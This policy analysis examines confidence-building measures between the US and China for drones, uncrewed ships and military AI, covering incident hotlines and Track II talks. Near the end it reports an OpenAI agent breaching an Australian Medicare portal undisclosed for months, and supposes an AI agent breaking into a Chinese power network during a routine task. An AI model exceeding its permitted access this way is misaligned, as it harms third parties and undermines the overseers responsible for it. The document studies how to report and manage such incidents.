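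The memorandum has other gaps. It discourages commanders from shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but does not cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. A 2015 supplement on aircraft gives little guidance on how two drones should avoid each other. CUES also leaves out uncrewed ships and provides no way to communicate with them.

The international collision regulations, known as the COLREGs, apply to ships in general, but they require human lookouts, which an uncrewed ship cannot have on board. They would also need new provisions on lights, sound signals, distress calls and the responsibilities of remote operators. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization planned for voluntary guidance on autonomous ships to take effect in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028.

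Britain and Russia have already drafted an amendment of the kind Shugart has in mind to their own incidents-at-sea agreement, which dates from 1986. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021), which the two countries signed in May 2021, deletes the word "manned" from the agreement's first article and bans deliberate jamming of the other side's communications. It also sets distances that a programmer could work with. Ships must make contact by radio when they come within 20 cables (two nautical miles) of each other by day, or 30 cables at night or in poor visibility.

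Russia's Defence Ministry prepared the draft, according to TASS, so Moscow did not object in principle to covering uncrewed craft. According to UK Parliament's *Protocol, done at Moscow on 27 May 2021, of amendments* (2021), the protocol was not in force when the British government published it in June 2021, though parliamentary scrutiny ended that July.

### Three ways to close the gaps

Shugart sets out three options for the United States, and recommends taking them in order:

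- Declare unilaterally that American uncrewed craft will follow the 2014 and 2015 US-China rules and CUES. Up to nine allies and partners, including Japan, Australia and the Philippines, could make similar declarations about CUES.
- Negotiate minor changes with China that extend the existing agreements to uncrewed craft. Both sides would follow international rules as far as practicable until those are updated.
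- Negotiate a fuller agreement, with radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, a ban on blinding their sensors or interfering with their controls, and a way to announce that one has "gone rogue".

Under the fuller agreement, either government could exempt its uncrewed systems at any time, except from the nuclear ban. This might make signing easier, but it would let a government drop the rules just when an accident would be most dangerous. If it announced the exemption, the other government would at least have a warning.

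The "gone rogue" signal could have helped State B judge whether State A had meant to shoot down State B's aircraft. If, before the drone fired, State A had reported losing control of it, State B would have had some reason to believe the shot was unintended. A report made afterwards would have been much weaker evidence.

But a state could falsely report a malfunction in advance as cover for an attack. An agreement could discourage this by letting the other side disable or destroy any craft whose owner had declared it out of control. Because honest reports would also put the craft at risk, a government might delay reporting a real malfunction while it tried to get its drone back.

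### The Black Sea collision

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They harassed it for nearly half an hour, flying close and dumping fuel on its wings and sensors, according to Kahn's article. One fighter then clipped the drone's propeller, and the American operators had to crash it into the sea.

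Shugart argues that dumping fuel on the aircraft and flying in front of it would have violated INCSEA if the aircraft had been crewed. The agreement required pilots to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's aircraft. If it had been extended to uncrewed aircraft, Washington could have called the interception a breach of a specific promise and raised it through the attachés and at the annual review.

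Shugart nevertheless doubts that a CBM would have prevented the collision, because a state can break an agreement whenever it thinks that is worthwhile. The harassment was clearly deliberate, since the pilots had half an hour to leave and Moscow later gave them medals. The contact itself may have been a mistake, because a pilot who hits a propeller endangers his own aircraft. Shugart also warns that a rule could make matters worse in a crisis if the injured side treats a violation as justification for escalating.

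The Reaper was under human control throughout. The programmers of an armed autonomous drone with a shoot-second rule would have had to decide whether dumping fuel on the drone or hitting its propeller counted as an attack, which no existing agreement settles. If they had decided that it did, the drone might have fired on a jet with a pilot inside.

### The CNAS-Hoover exercise

In 2023 CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, tried out Shugart's proposals in a tabletop exercise. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. Hoover's Jacquelyn Schneider divided the participants into groups and asked how the crisis might develop, depending on which CBMs were already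 in place. Founders Pledge, which helped to fund the project, reports that attendees included current and former US officials, military officers, diplomats, scholars and AI company experts.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that they concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused, or agreed and then cheated. Shugart argues that Washington would give up little, because it would probably program its drones to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would also pressure Beijing, and predictable American drones would remove one source of confusion even if Chinese drones behaved badly.

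If American drones would follow the rules anyway, though, the declaration would mainly change what China knows about them. That would help only if Chinese commanders believed the declaration, and Shugart acknowledges that an American initiative might make China more suspicious.

The exercise also suggested that the rules might fail in a full-blown crisis. Shooting down a drone lets a government show resolve without killing anyone, and Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Governments might therefore drop the rules so that they can attack drones instead of people.

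The argument is plausible, but one exercise can't show how often governments would behave this way. Neither Founders Pledge nor Breaking Defense gives the number of players. Participants had received a draft of Shugart's paper beforehand, which may have influenced their recommendations. With only a few groups, it is hard to tell whether differences in the results came from the rules or the people. By comparison, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used 580 players to test hypotheses about cyber operations and nuclear stability. A small exercise is better for finding unclear wording and reactions the drafters had not considered, and Founders Pledge thought this one had revealed several things to improve.

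The "half-rung" argument also applies to some rules more than others. In a crisis, each side may want to be free to jam or shoot down the other's drones, so rules that protect drones would probably be abandoned first. Rules that keep drones away from crewed ships and aircraft might last longer, because an accident that killed people would take away the low-risk option that made drones useful.

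## What have the US-China talks on military AI produced?

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI since 2019, and government officials have done so since 2024. The clearest results so far are a shared statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither covers how the two countries' drones should behave when they meet.

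### What unofficial talks can do

Track I talks are between governments, while Track II talks bring together experts who hold no government office. The experts can try out an idea without turning it into a negotiating position, and they can keep meeting when their governments are not speaking. But they cannot commit their governments to anything, and an American who hears a promising proposal from a professor in Beijing still has to guess how much support it has in the Chinese government.

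The main Track II dialogue on this subject began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest supports it through his Minderoo Foundation. At an event held by Brookings (2025), he traced the dialogue to a conversation with "a very senior leader" about the danger of an unrestrained AI arms race.

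The American and Chinese teams decided to write parallel glossaries, one each. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each side needed to know precisely what the other meant. Two lists at least make the differences visible, whereas a single list would have required compromise definitions, which can be so vague that both sides keep their own meanings without noticing.

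According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), the Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the Americans did not use the term, and the two teams had not finalised a joint glossary. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The difference could matter at sea. Suppose both governments promise to keep armed drones under human control. One takes this to mean that an officer approves every shot. The other takes it to mean that an officer approves the mission in the morning and can call it off. Both could keep their promise, yet the first would be shocked if the second's drone fired at a target no person had looked at.

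The participants have found it easier to agree on where to start. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao of the Tsinghua centre backed a suggestion by Melanie Sisson of Brookings that the two countries build a hierarchy of AI risks. Xiao also argued that the countries could keep competing if they did so transparently and predictably.

### The September 2026 proposals

Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who both took part in the dialogue, made more specific proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. A Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), summarises them.

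Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it.

Jiang proposed similar red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

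Unlike a rule on how close a drone may come, these rules would be hard for the other side to check. The victim of a cyberattack sees only the intrusion and cannot tell whether a person approved it. Even if both governments followed Sisson's rule, the victim would not know whether an attack was a malfunction or a hostile order.

Jiang's third proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, addresses this problem. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, the first government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because a government often won't know the cause in the first hour, and saying so avoids having to retract an explanation later.

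Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and each would handle them through a very different bureaucracy. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also covers nuclear weapons and missiles, while several US agencies share responsibility for it.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

US and Chinese officials first met for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Americans were trying to manage the technology's risks, while the Chinese saw AI more as another subject that could help steady the whole relationship, as climate change once had.

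That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This remains the firmest result of the official talks, since both leaders accepted the same specific wording. But it doesn't cover AI in early-warning systems or in cyber operations near nuclear command, the dangers Sisson and Jiang wrote about. In early 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by AsiaOne, saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

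In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Shortly before the meeting, CNAS (2026) had urged the administration to move the nuclear discussion down to working-level experts, who could settle what human control means in practice, and to widen it to include conventional weapons.

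The first session, held in September, was the first official US-China meeting of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, according to a report published beforehand, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on economics and trade. This arrangement gave the talks senior attention, but trade negotiators do not command the drones and ships that might be involved in a military incident.

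### What each government says was agreed

Trump and Xi met again in Washington later that month. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' written accounts. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. For that meeting, the American claim about military AI comes from an interview.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
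|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | White House fact sheet: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a two-way channel for incidents | Official readout: continue the dialogue, jointly prevent misuse, keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent on CNBC: humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xinhua report: communicate more about AI's security risks and keep AI under human control |

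The September accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The White House listed new institutions, while the Chinese readout stressed principles. Chinese media, including the financial outlet Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), have nonetheless treated the incident channel as agreed.

The two governments use different names for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But in the Xinhua report on Shenzhen, which Xiong (2026) edited for another Chinese outlet as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, only Trump uses that term, while Xi refers to artificial intelligence.

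The November accounts differ more seriously. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". The Xinhua report does not mention military decisions, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's account may well reflect what the leaders said to each other, but for now the evidence for the agreement is an American official's description of their conversation.

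Bessent was also inconsistent about the scope of the understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Requiring a human in every military decision would rule out a drone that fires on its own, but a rule limited to major actions would allow one in a small clash between patrols, which could then escalate. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

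### Is the incident channel operating?

The public record suggests that the warning channel is not operating yet. On 11 November, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two countries were setting up direct channels for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

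Much of the design was still undecided. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November session should settle. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report.

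### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

AsiaOne describes the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue as one "whose work helps inform official discussions". The timing suggests that the dialogue may have influenced the incident channel, since Sisson and Jiang published their proposals about two weeks before the White House announced it. But the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that the governments had been planning their talks since at least July. Participants in the dialogue may have raised the idea privately much earlier, though a hotline is also an obvious proposal, and Horowitz and Scharre had suggested one for autonomous incidents in 2021.

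The official channel also differs from the dedicated military hotline Jiang wanted, because the Treasury has led the American work on a channel for AI incidents in general. The 2024 nuclear statement is hard to trace to Track II too, since human control of nuclear launch was already American policy by 2022. Track II probably gave officials some tested language and a few people who understood the other side's position, but there is no public evidence that it caused either agreement.

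### How a notification would work

The most developed plan comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

- develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules
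- establish procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consult after an incident and review what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and non-military matters. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels, such as the two militaries' telephone link, would handle AI incidents in the physical world.

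Suppose an American company's AI agent, working on a routine task, breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. The American company notices and tells the US government. Officials check the incident against the agreed definitions, then send Beijing a written notice of what the agent did, when, and whether they think it was an accident. Someone in Beijing has to get the notice to the people deciding how to respond before they act. Weeks later, the two sides meet to review the logs and change the procedure if it was too slow.

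A recent case shows how the first step can fail. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

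Australia is an American ally and the portal was civilian, so the delay caused anger but no crisis. If the agent had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might have discovered it during those three months and concluded it was an American operation. A hotline between governments would not have helped unless Washington knew about the breach, so the channel also needs a rule about how quickly companies report breaches to their own government. Godek and Elmgren's inclusion of industry is therefore one of the more important parts of their design.

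### What the maritime talks suggest

Godek and Elmgren modelled their dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the 1998 arrangement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

The MMCA has lasted despite a break in its meetings. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The MMCA is therefore decent evidence that a narrow dialogue can survive a bad relationship. It is weaker evidence that such talks make incidents rarer, because there have been dangerous encounters since 1998.

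### Would Beijing pick up the phone?

Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts that a hotline would work when needed. In February 2023, a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying drifted across the United States, and Chinese officials refused to answer calls from American officials about it. Junior officers have little freedom to improvise, and AsiaOne quotes Freeman as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

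This is a serious objection to a channel meant for events that unfold in minutes, but it applies less when the United States has something to report. If an American system malfunctions, Washington can send a notice without needing a reply, and the notice may still reach China's leaders while they are deliberating. A Chinese malfunction is harder to handle because Beijing would have to speak first, and the officers who knew about the fault would need permission from leaders who might not yet have agreed on what to say. The balloon incident was of this second kind. As things stand, the channel would probably be more useful for explaining American accidents than Chinese ones.

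China's leaders could reduce the delay by deciding in advance which incidents an officer may report without asking, and by approving a short text for the first notice. China would concede very little by saying "We have lost control of a system and are investigating." It is unknown whether Beijing would delegate even that much, and Freeman's account of the Chinese system gives reason to doubt it.

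The best argument for routine contact before a crisis is that officials who have already agreed on definitions do not have to argue about them during an emergency, and that a call from a familiar person on a familiar subject is less alarming than one from a stranger. CNAS argued that exchanging views could help the two militaries distinguish accidents from intended uses of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the leaders' endorsement would yield "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

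### Trust without verification

Erica Lonergan's November 2026 assessment judges the agreed dialogue and channel as CBMs rather than arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. Both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions, but both also expect AI to bring large military advantages and know that openness could give some of them away.

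Lonergan's standard is fair, and it makes the absence of inspectors a less serious flaw. It also means that the channel depends on each government wanting to hear from the other, and the signals in November were mixed. Bessent praised the agreement on human control, but in the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, so Chinese officials may suspect that a request for incident data is an attempt to learn how good their systems are.

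Chinese writers still argue for communication. A commentary on the website China-US Focus warns that without working crisis channels, AI could speed up an isolated incident until human commanders lost control of it. China's 2021 position paper on military AI also listed strategic miscalculation and the loss of mutual trust among the dangers.

Shugart observes that China wants trust to come before inspections. That may be less of an obstacle here than for a treaty, because each government would report on itself and nobody would visit anyone's bases. Yuyuan Tantian even wants consequences for a government that fails to report. These would be difficult to enforce, but a failure to report would sometimes be noticed. If China found an American AI agent in one of its networks and had received no notice, it would know that Washington had either missed the breach or chosen to hide it. A false notice,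 like a false "gone rogue" signal, would be much harder to catch, because the other side would have only the logs it was given.
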